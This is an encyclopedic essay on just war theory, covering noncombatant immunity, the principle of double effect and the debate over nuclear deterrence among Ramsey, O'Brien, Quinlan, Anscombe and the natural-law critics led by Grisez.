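# Double effect and noncombatant immunity in the ethics of nuclear deterrence

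## The rule against killing civilians and why nuclear threats strain it

Just war theory, developed largely by Christian theologians and later by secular philosophers and lawyers, concerns when a state may go to war and how it may fight. One of its firmest rules is noncombatant immunity (also called the principle of discrimination or distinction), which forbids intentionally attacking people who take no part in the fighting. An army that bombs an arms factory may foresee civilian deaths in the surrounding streets without intending them, and a second principle, double effect, sets out when it may still attack. Nuclear weapons strain both principles because the states that own them try to prevent war by threatening destruction that would kill enormous numbers of civilians. From the 1960s on, philosophers and theologians argued over whether a state could make such a threat without violating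 noncombatant immunity.

### Who counts as innocent

Noncombatant immunity belongs to the part of just war theory that governs conduct in war. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, lists three conditions on that conduct. Discrimination limits whom soldiers may target, necessity rules out force that serves no military purpose, and proportionality rules out force whose harm to civilians is excessive for the good it does. Separate conditions govern the decision to go to war, chiefly that there be a just cause, such as resisting aggression. Theorists usually treat the two sets as independent, so a state can fight wrongly even in self-defense, and its just cause does not license it to bomb a city.

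The tradition often states the rule as a ban on killing "the innocent", which is misleading because the term means "not harming" and has nothing to do with personal responsibility. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1956) explains this in *Mr. Truman's Degree*, a pamphlet against Oxford's award of an honorary degree to the president who ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. A conscript who never wanted to fight is still harming, so his enemy may shoot him until he surrenders. A soldier asleep in camp remains a target because he still has a role in the war. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, makes the same point by comparing a wicked hairdresser in an enemy city, who supports his government's evil policies, with a conscript, full of love and regret, who is driving a tank towards you. You may kill the conscript but must spare the hairdresser. Nagel accepts that soldiers may therefore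 often kill people who do not deserve to die, and may not kill some who do, if anyone does.

Civilians who supply an army are harder to classify. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, separates people who make what soldiers need to fight from people who make what soldiers need to live. Workers in a tank factory are liable to attack in the factory but not in their homes. Workers in a food-processing plant keep their immunity even if they pack only army rations. Walzer concedes that this distinction may be "too finely drawn". Anscombe also accepts that there are borderline cases, but she denies that they are a reason to draw no line, and she thinks Hiroshima was clearly not one of them. She grants that, given the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives. She still considers their use murder, because the people who decided on it chose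 to kill the innocent as a means to an end.

Philosophers call someone who reasons like this an absolutist, meaning that they hold some acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, to be wrong whatever the consequences. An absolutist can still care a great deal about consequences. As Nagel describes the view, people should do as much good as they can within certain limits, but they may not cross those limits however much good it would do.

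### Double effect

An absolutist cannot forbid every act that leads to an innocent death. Nagel observes that sometimes an innocent person will die whatever anyone does, as when two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and such a ban would then forbid every option. Walzer doubts that soldiers could fight anywhere but in deserts and at sea without endangering civilians, so the ban would also rule out almost all war. The absolutist's ban therefore has to apply to what people intend.

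Under the principle of double effect, a harm that would be wrong to cause as an end or a means may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen, unintended and proportionate side effect. A result counts as intended if it is the agent's end or his chosen means to that end, and as merely foreseen if he expects it but it is neither. The principle's usual source is *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article in Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*. Aquinas argues that a man who fights off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, so that the attacker's death is "beside the intention". He adds that the defence becomes unlawful if the man uses more violence than he needs.

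Whether Aquinas meant quite what later writers took from him is disputed. Some interpreters think he forbade a private person to want the attacker's death as an ultimate end and allowed it as a means, which would make the passage no source for the modern principle. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, argued against that reading in 1949 and gave the principle its standard modern form, with four conditions that an act must meet together:

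1. The act is not wrong in itself. It is good, or at least morally indifferent; in war, Walzer says, this means that it is a legitimate act of war.
2. The harm is not the end. The agent aims at the good effect and does not seek the bad one for its own sake.
3. The harm is not the means. The good effect does not come about through the bad one.
4. The good is proportionate. The agent has a reason grave enough to justify permitting the harm.

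Mangan's own wording of the second condition is broader and rules out any intention to cause the harm. Because people intend their means as well as their ends, this condition overlaps with the third, and Walzer combines the two.

Proportionality requires that the expected good of an act be great enough to justify its expected unintended harm. In international law, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Hurka quotes, forbids attacks whose incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under this standard, an air force may bomb a vital munitions factory if a few civilians will unavoidably die, but may not kill thousands for a trivial gain. The condition gives little guidance between those cases, and Hurka does not think that anyone could apply it mechanically. He argues that only the goods contained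 in the just cause count, so even if a war would pull the world out of a recession, that economic benefit could not justify killing. Proportionality also applies to a war as a whole. Hurka says that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war, yet most people think that a military defence of the country would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war.

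Walzer thinks the four conditions of double effect are too lenient on soldiers. His example is Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War, whose unit was clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. Richards and a comrade shouted down one cellar twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family was below. Shouting was risky, since any German soldiers in the cellar might have come out firing. Double effect would have let Richards throw his bombs without warning, because the target was legitimate, he had no wish to harm civilians, their deaths would have served no purpose of his, and the number of deaths over time would probably have been acceptable. Walzer concludes that a soldier must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, "accepting costs to himself". The Stanford Encyclopedia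 of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* finds this convincing, and lists among the common misreadings of the principle the idea that a harm is permissible simply because the agent foresaw it without intending it.

### The terror bomber and the tactical bomber

The standard example of double effect compares two bomber pilots. In McMahan's version, from *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), both are fighting in a just war, and both drop bombs that destroy a military facility and the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the hospital will be destroyed too. The terror bomber attacks the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to demolish the hospital, and he wants the children dead so that the enemy government will be frightened into surrendering. In *Morality and Consequences*, his 1980 Tanner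 Lectures, Bennett supposes that either raid would kill ten thousand civilians and that the probabilities are equal, so that he can examine the difference in intention on its own.

Both pilots bomb a military facility, which is a legitimate act of war. Gould's *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* applies the conditions to a similar pair and calls their acts "materially identical". As Bennett says, neither pilot has to regard civilian deaths as desirable in themselves, and the terror bomber might be delighted to win the war without them.

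The two pilots differ in the means they use. The tactical bomber gains his military advantage by destroying the facility, and the deaths in the hospital contribute nothing to it. The terror bomber gets his result through the deaths, since without them there would be no terror and no surrender. His raid therefore fails the test, and an absolutist would condemn it even if an early peace were worth ten thousand lives. The tactical bomber must still show that his military gain is large enough to justify the deaths he causes. If the facility made little difference to the war, those deaths would be disproportionate and his raid would be wrong too.

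Many philosophers doubt that the difference between the pilots matters so much. Bennett points out that the tactical bomber would also rather have the civilians die than call off his raid, and needs "a pretty good excuse" for that. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom McMahan quotes, finds it absurd that a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs should look to his own intentions for the answer. She thinks the reasons for and against are facts about the world, which are the same for both men. McMahan replies that a terror bomber already has his reason for bombing and can sensibly ask whether he may bomb for *that* reason, and that the answer is no. This reply seems fair, but it shows only that the question makes sense, and someone who thinks intentions are irrelevant to what is permissible will answer it differently. In 2009 McMahan judged that double effect had probably become a minority view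 among moral philosophers, after a consensus in its favour that had lasted until about forty years earlier. The debate over deterrence began during that consensus, and most participants argued about how the principle applied. Much of that argument concerned the closeness problem, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely tied to what an agent intends that it must count as intended too.

### Nuclear deterrence

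Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the enemy fear nuclear retaliation. An essay in VQR, an American quarterly, contrasts it with the traditional military goal of denying the enemy his objective. No effective defence exists against a full-scale nuclear attack, so a state relies on the prospect of punishment. Walzer writes that when two hostile states both do this, each is too frightened of the other to strike. He calls deterrence a "bloodless strategy", and the people it threatens go about their lives hardly noticing that they are hostages.

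Countervalue targeting means aiming nuclear weapons at cities, populations or the civilian economy. It was the basis of "massive retaliation", the threat to answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. Walzer describes massive retaliation as modelled on Hiroshima.

Counterforce targeting means aiming weapons at an enemy's military forces and installations. American strategists developed plans for it in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and some moral theorists took them up eagerly because they suggested that the choice of target mattered, not the kind of weapon. Actual plans did not fit the two definitions neatly. The counterforce strategy that Walzer describes also covered major economic targets, though not entire cities. Civilian deaths caused by an attack on a military target are called collateral deaths, a term that leaves open whether the attacker intends them.

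A conditional intention is a settled will to do something if a certain event happens, such as retaliating if attacked. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* stresses that forming an intention for the future already commits a person, even if they later change their mind or the occasion never arises. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a typical case in which a defender intends and threatens to retaliate against a wrongdoer, although retaliating might well be wrong, perhaps because it would seriously harm other people. Such an intention is morally odd because it seems evil, yet having it may prevent the harm.

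Walzer compares nuclear deterrence to a state that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. Even if its police never killed anyone and loathed the policy they had sworn to carry out, Walzer would still condemn them for their commitment to murder. He also considers a computer that launches the missiles automatically after an enemy strike, without any further human decision. He thinks this makes no moral difference, because the people who designed or ordered the system would have planned the retaliation and intended it to happen if the enemy struck.

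### The problem and three answers

Deterrence requires a threat, because an enemy who expects no retaliation has no reason to fear it. Carrying out the threat would kill vast numbers of civilians, and a strike on cities would kill them on purpose, which noncombatant immunity forbids. A sincere threat also seems to include the intention to carry it out. Many people in this debate accept the wrongful intentions principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do. On that principle, a state does wrong for as long as it maintains such a deterrent, even if it never fires a missile. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan calls this the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence and probably the most widely accepted, though he thinks the argument fails and opposes deterrence on other grounds.

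Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, divides those who defend deterrence but reject all-out nuclear war into people who think some uses of the weapons may be legitimate and people who would keep the weapons but rule out using them. Their disagreement with each other, and with those who reject deterrence altogether, produced three main answers. The American theologian Paul Ramsey did most to develop the first, which is that a state can keep its nuclear strikes, and so its threats, within the rule against killing civilians by aiming only at military targets. Writers in the natural-law tradition, which grounds morality in reasoning about basic human goods, replied that no real deterrent can stay within the rule, because any real deterrent includes a will to kill the innocent. The third answer is that a state may be permitted to threaten a strike it would not be permitted to carry out.

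## Paul Ramsey's case for deterrence through threats to military targets

Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, wrote two books on the ethics of war in the 1960s, *War and the Christian Conscience* and *The Just War* (1968). According to an essay in the American magazine *Providence*, they were the first scholarly theological books on just war in more than three and a half centuries and began the modern revival of the subject.

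Ramsey drew the rules of war from the Christian duty to love one's neighbour. When someone attacks a neighbour, love requires protecting the victim, by force if necessary. The attacker is a neighbour too, so the defender may use only as much force as is needed to protect the victim. Enemy civilians attack nobody, so love never permits a direct and intended attack on them, though it may permit an attack on enemy soldiers that also harms civilians. Ramsey took double effect to be a rule about how to love one's neighbours and did not rest it on natural law. In *The Vatican Council on Modern War*, Ramsey (1966) writes that in war we may never directly kill anyone who is not "the bearer of the force" we have to oppose. Gibbs (1997), in *Noncombatant Immunity and Military Necessity*, counts him as an absolutist on this point.

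### Threats against cities

Ramsey rejected any deterrent that included a threat to destroy cities, however well the threat might work. He asked readers to imagine a Labor Day weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because every driver has discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. He argued that this method would be wrong even if it regulated traffic perfectly, because it makes innocent lives "the direct object of attack" and uses them as a mere means of restraining the drivers. Walzer objects that the babies, unlike the hostages of deterrence, would probably be traumatised for life. He adds that nobody on that weekend would set out to kill a baby, whereas deterrence depends on a readiness to kill civilians on purpose.

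Ramsey condemned that readiness in another passage, which Walzer quotes with approval: "Whatever is wrong to do is wrong to threaten", provided that threatening includes meaning to do it. If bombing a population is murder, a sincere threat to bomb one is murderous. This is the wrongful intentions principle applied to cities. The proviso limits the principle to threats that a government means, which leaves out bluffs, and Ramsey for a time tried to use that exception.

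Many people who agreed with Ramsey about cities concluded that nuclear deterrence should be abandoned. Ramsey thought that they and the defenders of city deterrence both wrongly assumed that a nuclear state must either threaten total destruction or disarm. He also warned that people who came to believe that every part of deterrence was wicked would see no way to avoid wickedness and would "set no limits on it". Walzer accepts this warning for conventional war. He thinks it applies to nuclear war only if someone can describe limits that are plausible and morally significant, and he denies that Ramsey did so.

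### Which nuclear strikes could be just

Ramsey held that a state may seriously threaten a nuclear strike only if the strike itself would be permissible, so he had to show that some nuclear strikes would be. He made the case in two essays, "The Limits of Nuclear War" (1963) and "Again, the Justice of Deterrence" (1965), and reprinted both in *The Just War* with a reply to the political scientist Robert W. Tucker. Walzer reports that Ramsey at various times defended using tactical nuclear weapons against invading armies, and strategic weapons against nuclear installations, conventional bases and isolated economic targets. Ramsey also required each strike to be proportionate, and he did not expect that every one would be.

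The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops, gave Ramsey some unexpected support. In December 1965 it condemned "any act of war aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities", or of wide areas with their people, as a crime against God and man. News reports misrepresented this as a ban on all nuclear war. Ramsey thought it was much less than that as policy but much more as principle, because the bishops had condemned a way of aiming rather than a type of weapon. He suggests that by "scientific weapons" they may have meant to include the conventional explosives that air forces had used indiscriminately before Hiroshima.

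Recent popes had argued mainly from proportionality. Pius XII and John XXIII had warned that modern weapons could make even a defensive war so destructive that it amounted to subjugating the enemy. On that reasoning, a defensive war would be permissible as long as its damage was proportionate. The council added a separate rule that even a country defending itself may not attack civilians directly. Ramsey admits that he was perhaps "inordinately gratified", because he had worried that the Catholic Church would drop the principle of discrimination in its eagerness to condemn nuclear war altogether, leaving him to defend the principle without his strongest allies.

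The council was guarded about deterrence itself. It noted that many people thought deterrence the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort", but it also called the arms race a treacherous trap. Eleven prelates, inspired by Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, wanted the council to say plainly that deterrence lessens the danger of war. Ramsey was glad they failed, because he thought deterrence both lessens and aggravates the danger. He did suggest that the bishops might have specified the limits on what a state may threaten, namely "not indiscriminate acts of war".

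He also emphasized their remark that modern weapons provide "a kind of occasion" for atrocities. Ramsey inferred from the word "occasion" that leaders who use such weapons are not compelled to commit atrocities. His theory depends on this, because if any use of nuclear weapons inevitably led to the destruction of cities, there would be no just nuclear war to threaten.

### A levelled city as a side effect

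Tucker thought the council had left a loophole. He and Ramsey argued over the word "indiscriminately", in an exchange described in Political Theology's *The Nuclear Revolution and the Bellum Contra Bellum Justum*. Ramsey took Tucker to want a ban on any act of war aimed at destroying an entire city, with no exception for an attack that someone had aimed with discrimination. He replied that an attacker could in theory level a city and kill its inhabitants without violating noncombatant immunity, on three conditions:

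1. The attacker directly targets only what he may attack, such as a missile base.
2. He does not directly target anyone who is immune from attack.
3. The civilian deaths are incidental to the military effort.

Suppose an enemy bases missile submarines in a port, and any warhead able to destroy them would also destroy the town. An attacker who chose a larger warhead than he needed, to make sure of killing the dockers' families, would break the second condition even though his target was legitimate. If he counted on the loss of the town to frighten the enemy government into surrender, he would break the third.

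None of the conditions mentions how many people die. Ramsey accused Tucker of reasoning backwards, from the devastation to what the attacker must have intended. Political Theology reports that Ramsey distinguished an agent's motives, intentions and ends. He thought Tucker had confused intentions with private motives, and then both with foreknowledge, so that everything an attacker foresaw counted as intended. Ramsey wanted to judge the attack by its aim, which an observer can often find in the military plan without examining the attacker's feelings.

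Tucker also argued that when an attack on a legitimate target kills a great many civilians, their deaths are part of the means by which the attacker destroys the target, and so indirectly a means to victory. If so, the attack fails double effect. Ramsey answered that such deaths are incidental. In my example, the blast destroys the submarines in the port, and the deaths in the town contribute nothing to that result. Ramsey also rejected Tucker's phrase "indirectly intended". The traditional phrase, he said, is "unintended but indirectly done", so "indirectly" describes the act, and there is no intention to kill.

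This doctrine would be alarming without some further limit on the attacker, and Ramsey relied on proportionality to provide it. Tucker had split proportionality into the question of whether the force used protects what is at risk and the question of whether it serves or erodes the values at stake. He thought the second question gave statesmen hardly any guidance. Ramsey thought the division was unnecessary and equated proportionality with political prudence. He wrote that a perfectly discriminating attack "may or may not be a proportionate cost" for the political good it serves.

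Few military targets could justify destroying a city, so Ramsey's three conditions permit less in practice than they seem to. Still, when a legitimate target is in a city, only a judgment of prudence protects the residents from an attack on it. Tucker thought nuclear weapons had made that protection far too weak, and he may have been right.

### Four sources of deterrence

Even if some nuclear strikes are permissible, they may not be frightening enough to prevent a war. For Kenny the crucial question is whether any use of nuclear weapons is both ethically justified and "sufficiently extensive to underpin the deterrent threat". An aggressor might well put up with the loss of a few remote bases. Ramsey found four sources of deterrence, adding each in case the others proved too weak.

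The most straightforward source of deterrence is the threat to the enemy's forces. A state can threaten to answer aggression by destroying armies, airfields and missiles, and mean it, without intending any wrong. The enemy also has more reason to believe this threat than a threat to cities. Walzer points out that a government might see some purpose in threatening to destroy cities but could have none in doing so after its own cities had been destroyed. Strategists worried that an enemy would notice this. A government could at least imagine fighting a limited war against military forces, which strengthened the intention behind the threat.

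Ramsey placed most weight on collateral deaths, believing that the civilian deaths caused by counterforce war "in its maximum form" would be enough to deter a potential aggressor. Walzer reconstructs the reasoning sympathetically before he criticises it. In his reconstruction, the state does not plan these deaths and would avoid them if it could. It merely points out to its enemy that even a justly fought war would cause them. If causing the deaths as a side effect would be justifiable, then it is also justifiable to call them to the enemy's attention now and to welcome any fear this produces.

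To frighten a determined aggressor, the expected deaths probably have to be far out of proportion to the value of any particular military target. Ramsey replied to this problem that "the threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat". As Walzer explains it, Ramsey weighs the deaths in an actual strike against the value of a missile base, but the threat of those deaths against the value of world peace. Walzer allows that the argument may be right, but thinks it leaves the proportionality rule empty, because a state may then threaten any number of deaths so long as they would be collateral.

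The reply also fits badly with Ramsey's own principle that it is wrong to sincerely threaten what it would be wrong to do, since a disproportionate strike would be wrong to carry out. He could answer that the state intends to carry out only proportionate strikes and lets the enemy fear worse. That would be consistent with the principle, but deterrence would then depend partly on the enemy's uncertainty about what the state will do. Walzer also objects that Ramsey depends on deaths he claims not to intend, and this became the main objection to the theory.

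Ramsey's next source of deterrence was uncertainty. Missiles that can hit a base can also hit a city. He argued that however often and sincerely a government declares that it will aim only at forces, the enemy can never be certain that its cities will survive "the fury or the fog of war". Because this ambiguity is inherent in the weapons, they deter regardless of what their owner intends, so the government need not threaten cities, even by a hint.

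Walzer agrees that conventional weapons are innocently ambiguous in this way. A man with a rifle could shoot bystanders, but we do not conclude that he is threatening them. Walzer thinks the bomb is different, because its makers designed it to kill whole populations and states keep it for the fear it causes. People are responsible for the threats they live by, he writes, "even if they don't speak them out loud". Ramsey is surely right that no government can make its missiles incapable of hitting a city, but it is less clear that a government that relies on this fact for its safety can treat it as no part of its policy.

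Ramsey's last source of deterrence was bluff, in case a reckless enemy still needed persuading. He distinguished appearing committed to attacks on cities from being committed to them, and wrote that "only the appearance should be cultivated". Walzer, who finds him unusually reluctant to explain himself here, takes this to mean that a government may hint at massive retaliation without planning or intending it. William V. O'Brien's *Just-War Doctrine in a Nuclear Context* (1983) describes a range of possibilities, from making threats with no intention of carrying them out to simply possessing the weapons. Ramsey did not expect an enemy to call the bluff, because the enemy could not be sure that moral scruples would survive an actual attack. The proviso in his principle seemed to permit all this, since he had called a threat murderous only if the government meant it.

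### Why Ramsey gave up the bluff

Ramsey later abandoned this last source. O'Brien says he did so in the face of criticism, notably from practical men who could not imagine running an entire national security system on a bluff. Ramsey also gave a moral reason, in a 1973 statement that O'Brien quotes. He had come to think that deliberate ambiguity about using nuclear weapons against populations is impossible "unless it is (immorally) meant", and that it had not been a very good idea in the first place.

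Appearing ready to destroy cities might require actually being ready. Walzer mentions that a nuclear state trains thousands of men in the techniques of mass destruction and drills them in instant obedience. A president might privately resolve never to destroy a city, but the crews have to be ready to do it if the threat is to impress the enemy. In that case, Ramsey's principle condemns the policy after all, because the crews are ready to destroy a city even if the president is not.

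The 1973 statement concerns ambiguity that a government creates deliberately. It does not affect the threat to military forces or the appeal to collateral deaths, and it probably does not affect the weapons' inherent ambiguity, which exists whatever a government does. Four years later, Walzer was still criticising the deliberate kind as the last step in Ramsey's design. A fair assessment of Ramsey's mature theory should exclude deliberate ambiguity, and the prospect of collateral deaths must then provide even more of the deterrence.

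### O'Brien and the room for military necessity

O'Brien, a professor of government at Georgetown University, reached a similar policy from a looser principle. He agreed with Ramsey that a state should threaten only what it could morally do, and he thought threatening to destroy cities failed that test. He also rejected bluffing, arguing that weapons "lying about like so much hardware" deter nobody unless a state has deployed them and has a credible will to use them.

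They disagreed about noncombatant immunity. O'Brien considered three ways of understanding it. He rejected the strictest, a ban on every attack with foreseen civilian deaths, because he saw it as pacifism. Double effect is less strict, but he doubted that ordinary statesmen or commanders could accept that they did not "intend" to kill people they knew lived in the target area. He therefore treated immunity as a relative rule, under which commanders must concentrate their attacks on military objectives and keep civilian losses down. Whether they have done enough depends on proportionality. On this view, a nuclear missile site would justify proportionate civilian deaths nearby, but the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War was wrong because the military target was of ordinary importance and the damage to a mainly civilian area was disproportionate.

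O'Brien's reasons were partly historical. He argued that the rule of noncombatant immunity had grown out of the practice of armies, and that by 1945 armies had broken it so widely that international lawyers no longer treated it as a reliable source of law. Most people regard the Allied war against Hitler as just, although it included the area bombing of cities. O'Brien inferred that a war with a strong just cause may remain just despite some serious violations in its conduct. He acknowledged that his approach would probably accept more collateral deaths than double effect would, but he held that no version of the rule permits an attack on a city as such.

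Gibbs, a US Army chaplain who compared Ramsey and O'Brien, concluded that their views could not be combined, because Ramsey treats noncombatant immunity as an absolute duty and O'Brien weighs it against military need. This seems right. In the argument about deterrence, O'Brien avoids the awkward question of what a bomber intends, but does so by weakening the rule that Ramsey was trying to keep.

O'Brien was more specific than Ramsey about which strikes were permissible, and more open about the risks. He could imagine proportionate nuclear attacks on tanks advancing through open country, on an enemy airfield, or on a missile base in the Siberian wilderness. But he worried about escalation and the cumulative effect of many such attacks. Commanders might lose contact with their own forces, fallout might spread far beyond the targets, and the enemy might ignore any limits or mistake accurate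 missiles for preparations to strike first. He thought a nuclear defence of Western Europe could conceivably stay within just-war limits, but that the odds against it were considerable. He therefore wanted stronger conventional forces, so that NATO would need nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack.

O'Brien recommended a counterforce deterrent anyway, because he thought there was "really no alternative". He argued that the United States needed a deterrent, that the existing one appeared to be immoral, and that this was the only replacement that might be both effective and just. His argument gives a good reason to look for a moral counterforce deterrent, but it cannot show that one exists. O'Brien acknowledged that it was "by no means certain" that his approach was feasible.

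### Quinlan's defence

Sir Michael Quinlan, a Catholic and a senior official in the British Ministry of Defence, defended deterrence in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Quinlan 1987), a response to the American Catholic bishops' 1983 pastoral letter. The bishops were willing to tolerate the possession of nuclear weapons, at least for a while, but seemed to him to condemn virtually every use of them. Quinlan also accepted deterrence, but he thought that combining it with such a condemnation was "flawed in practice and logic" and unlikely to sustain that acceptance for long. O'Brien had made the same criticism four years earlier, while the letter was still in draft.

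If possession without any permissible use makes no sense, a defender of deterrence must hold that some nuclear strikes would be permissible even though they would kill civilians. Quinlan accepted this. According to Wicker's *Double Effect* (2009), Quinlan admitted that some killing of innocent people was unavoidable in a nuclear strategy, but claimed that it could be "morally tolerable" as a side effect that was not directly intended. This is close to Ramsey's position on collateral deaths. Wicker calls the phrase ambiguous and the argument fallacious, and he attacks it partly by using Quinlan's own example about a motorway.

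Quinlan did not think that anyone could sensibly fight a major nuclear war. *On Nuclear Deterrence* (Wicker, 2011), a discussion of his letters, describes him as mainly concerned with preventing war. He believed that nuclear weapons had in effect given governments infinite destructive power, which no state could use, and so had made major war between nuclear states a logical absurdity. But his argument depends on a permissible strike, and a critic might ask how a power that no state can use could supply one. Such a strike would have to be a much smaller use of the weapons, which is also where Ramsey and O'Brien had looked for an answer.

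Ramsey did not regard deterrence as a permanent arrangement. In *Thinking about Nuclear Weapons*, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), he wrote that it "cannot be right to acquiesce uncritically", for the rest of history, in a peace that rests partly on the threat of colossal disaster. As long as the weapons existed, he argued, governments had a duty to reduce the weapons' costs and risks, to get the most out of their power to prevent war, and to work towards a world that could be secure without them.

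## The natural-law case that any real deterrent includes a will to kill the innocent

Ramsey, O'Brien and Quinlan all believed that a government could keep a nuclear deterrent without meaning to murder anyone. Several philosophers and theologians in the natural-law tradition, most of them Catholics, thought this was self-deception. They argued that the Cold War deterrents depended on a real willingness to kill civilians, and that countries had to give them up even if it meant defeat.

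Natural-law critics of deterrence began as a small minority. In 1961 Walter Stein edited *Nuclear Weapons and Christian Conscience*, a collection of essays by Anscombe, Peter Geach and others. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalls that fervent anticommunism was then thought to keep most Catholics close to the Western governments. In her essay, Anscombe attacked fellow Catholics who had come to accept the bombing of cities.

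### Anscombe on "directing" an intention

In *War and Murder* (1961), Anscombe argues that rulers need violent force to restrain criminals and foreign enemies, and that they and their soldiers may kill on purpose. She dismisses the idea that a soldier may shoot an enemy only if he does not intend the man's death. Her absolute ban on intentional killing protects only the innocent. This includes people who grow crops or make clothes, even though they may hinder an invading army by keeping their country alive. An army that targets them commits murder.

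Anscombe partly blames pacifism for the bombing of cities. She argues that people who accept the pacifist teaching that all killing is wicked, but still mean to fight, conclude that they cannot avoid wickedness, so "they set no limits to it". Ramsey later echoed this passage when he warned about people who thought every part of deterrence wicked.

She also blames the misuse of double effect, although she thinks Christian ethics cannot do without the principle. If people were as responsible for what they foresee as for what they do, no absolute prohibition would survive. Suppose an innocent man will die unless someone else does something wicked. On that view, anyone who refused would be his murderer, and could only weigh one evil against the other.

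Anscombe traces the misuse to a false picture of intention. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers and theologians had tended to think of an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will. On that picture, you can make any action lawful by "directing" your intention, which in practice means "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. Some seventeenth-century writers argued that a servant could hold the ladder for his criminal master if he was only trying to keep his job. Anscombe saw the same trick in the Catholic bomber who obliterates a city and tells himself that the deaths are accidental. She knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had told him that the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been in those cities by accident.

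She answers that people intend the means they choose, whatever they say to themselves. A man who goes to prison rather than do something wrong may know that he will lose his job, but nobody would say he intends to lose it, because the loss doesn't serve his purpose. A bomber who destroys a city to make its government surrender does intend the destruction, because it is his means of forcing the surrender.

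In her earlier pamphlet on Truman, Anscombe does not call it murder when an air force attacks dockyards and munitions factories as carefully as it can, although it will certainly kill some innocent people. But she does call it murder when an attacker can reach a military target only by attacking something larger that includes many innocent people. She prints a letter from a Dutch correspondent, who wrote that the British had bombed the dykes of Zeeland and drowned the people living behind them. Anscombe explains that the British did this to trap some fleeing German troops. A nuclear strike on submarines in a port looks more like the bombing of the dykes than a careful raid on a dockyard. Wicker, who draws on Anscombe, extends the charge of murder to any order to use a nuclear bomb. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, doubts that even the bomber of a munitions factory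 merely foresees the civilian deaths.

### From killing to threatening

Anscombe's two essays are mainly about killing, and a deterrent that works may never kill anyone. Germain Grisez, an American professor of Christian ethics, did most to extend the argument to threats. He condemned the nuclear deterrent briefly in a 1970 article on the ethics of killing, at a time when, he later said, few people were interested. He returned to it around 1982 in a short article, *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (Grisez 1982), and a longer lecture, Grisez's *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*. He then wrote *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) with the lawyer John Finnis and the philosopher Joseph Boyle. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

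1. Choosing to kill the innocent is always wrong.
2. A will to kill if something happens has the same moral quality as a will to kill unconditionally.
3. The nuclear deterrent is a public act that includes a conditional will to kill the innocent.
4. Those who take part in it must therefore give it up at once, whatever follows.

None of these steps implies that every use of nuclear weapons is wrong. Grisez accepts that a nuclear strike on an invading army or fleet might be legitimate. He does not object to deterrence in general either, since a father who may shoot a kidnapper may also threaten to shoot one. Critics sometimes attacked a simpler argument. In *The American Hierarchy and Nuclear Weapons*, the Jesuit John Langan criticized an "absolutist argument" that starts from the claim that every nuclear strike would be wrong. He described hypothetical strikes on tank formations and missile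 silos that would satisfy just war theory. His examples refute that claim, but they do not affect Grisez's premises.

Grisez bases the first premise, the ban on killing the innocent, on the claim that human life is good in itself and not merely useful for other things. A morally good will has to be open to the good of persons, and a choice to kill someone closes the will to that good. The 1987 book takes the ban from what it calls "common morality", the moral teaching of the Jewish and Christian traditions.

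In a 1988 review, *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, James Turner Johnson thinks the natural-law case conflates two principles. One is noncombatant immunity, which he describes as a historical rule of war that grew partly out of prudence and need not rest on religion. The other is the command in Exodus not to slay "the innocent and righteous," which is religious and absolute. Johnson grants that the two overlap, and that in the West the rule of war depends on the religious command for its continuing strength. But he denies that they are identical, and he doubts that Western thinking about war has ever treated noncombatant immunity as absolute.

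Anscombe would not have accepted this. She says that the ban on killing civilians, unlike the Queensberry Rules of boxing, does not depend on anyone having written it down or agreed to it. Johnson may well be right about the history, but the argument against deterrence does not need the rule of war. Grisez defines the innocent as people who are not, and have not been, engaged in harmful, unjust violence. Small children in Moscow fit that definition regardless of what armies have agreed. Johnson would have to show that the religious command also allows exceptions, which his history of the rule of war cannot do.

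**Conditional intentions.** Grisez compares a nuclear state to a terrorist who carries a bomb and will set it off if he does not get his way. The terrorist hopes that nobody will die, but Grisez considers him a murderer already. The condition limits only whether he will act on his willingness to kill, which is already complete. The 1987 book uses the example of a bank robber with a hostage, which *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, by the philosopher James Hanink, describes in detail. The robber means to kill the hostage if the guards attack. He does not expect them to attack, does not want to kill anyone, and makes the threat so that he will not have to. Defenders of deterrence make the same three points about nuclear weapons, but nobody thinks that these points excuse the robber.

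The example relies on the wrongful intentions principle, and Hanink gives the authors' reason for accepting it. An act shapes the person who chooses it as well as the world, and someone who forms the intention to kill the innocent has already taken on a murderer's character. Many American philosophers followed Kavka in rejecting the principle.

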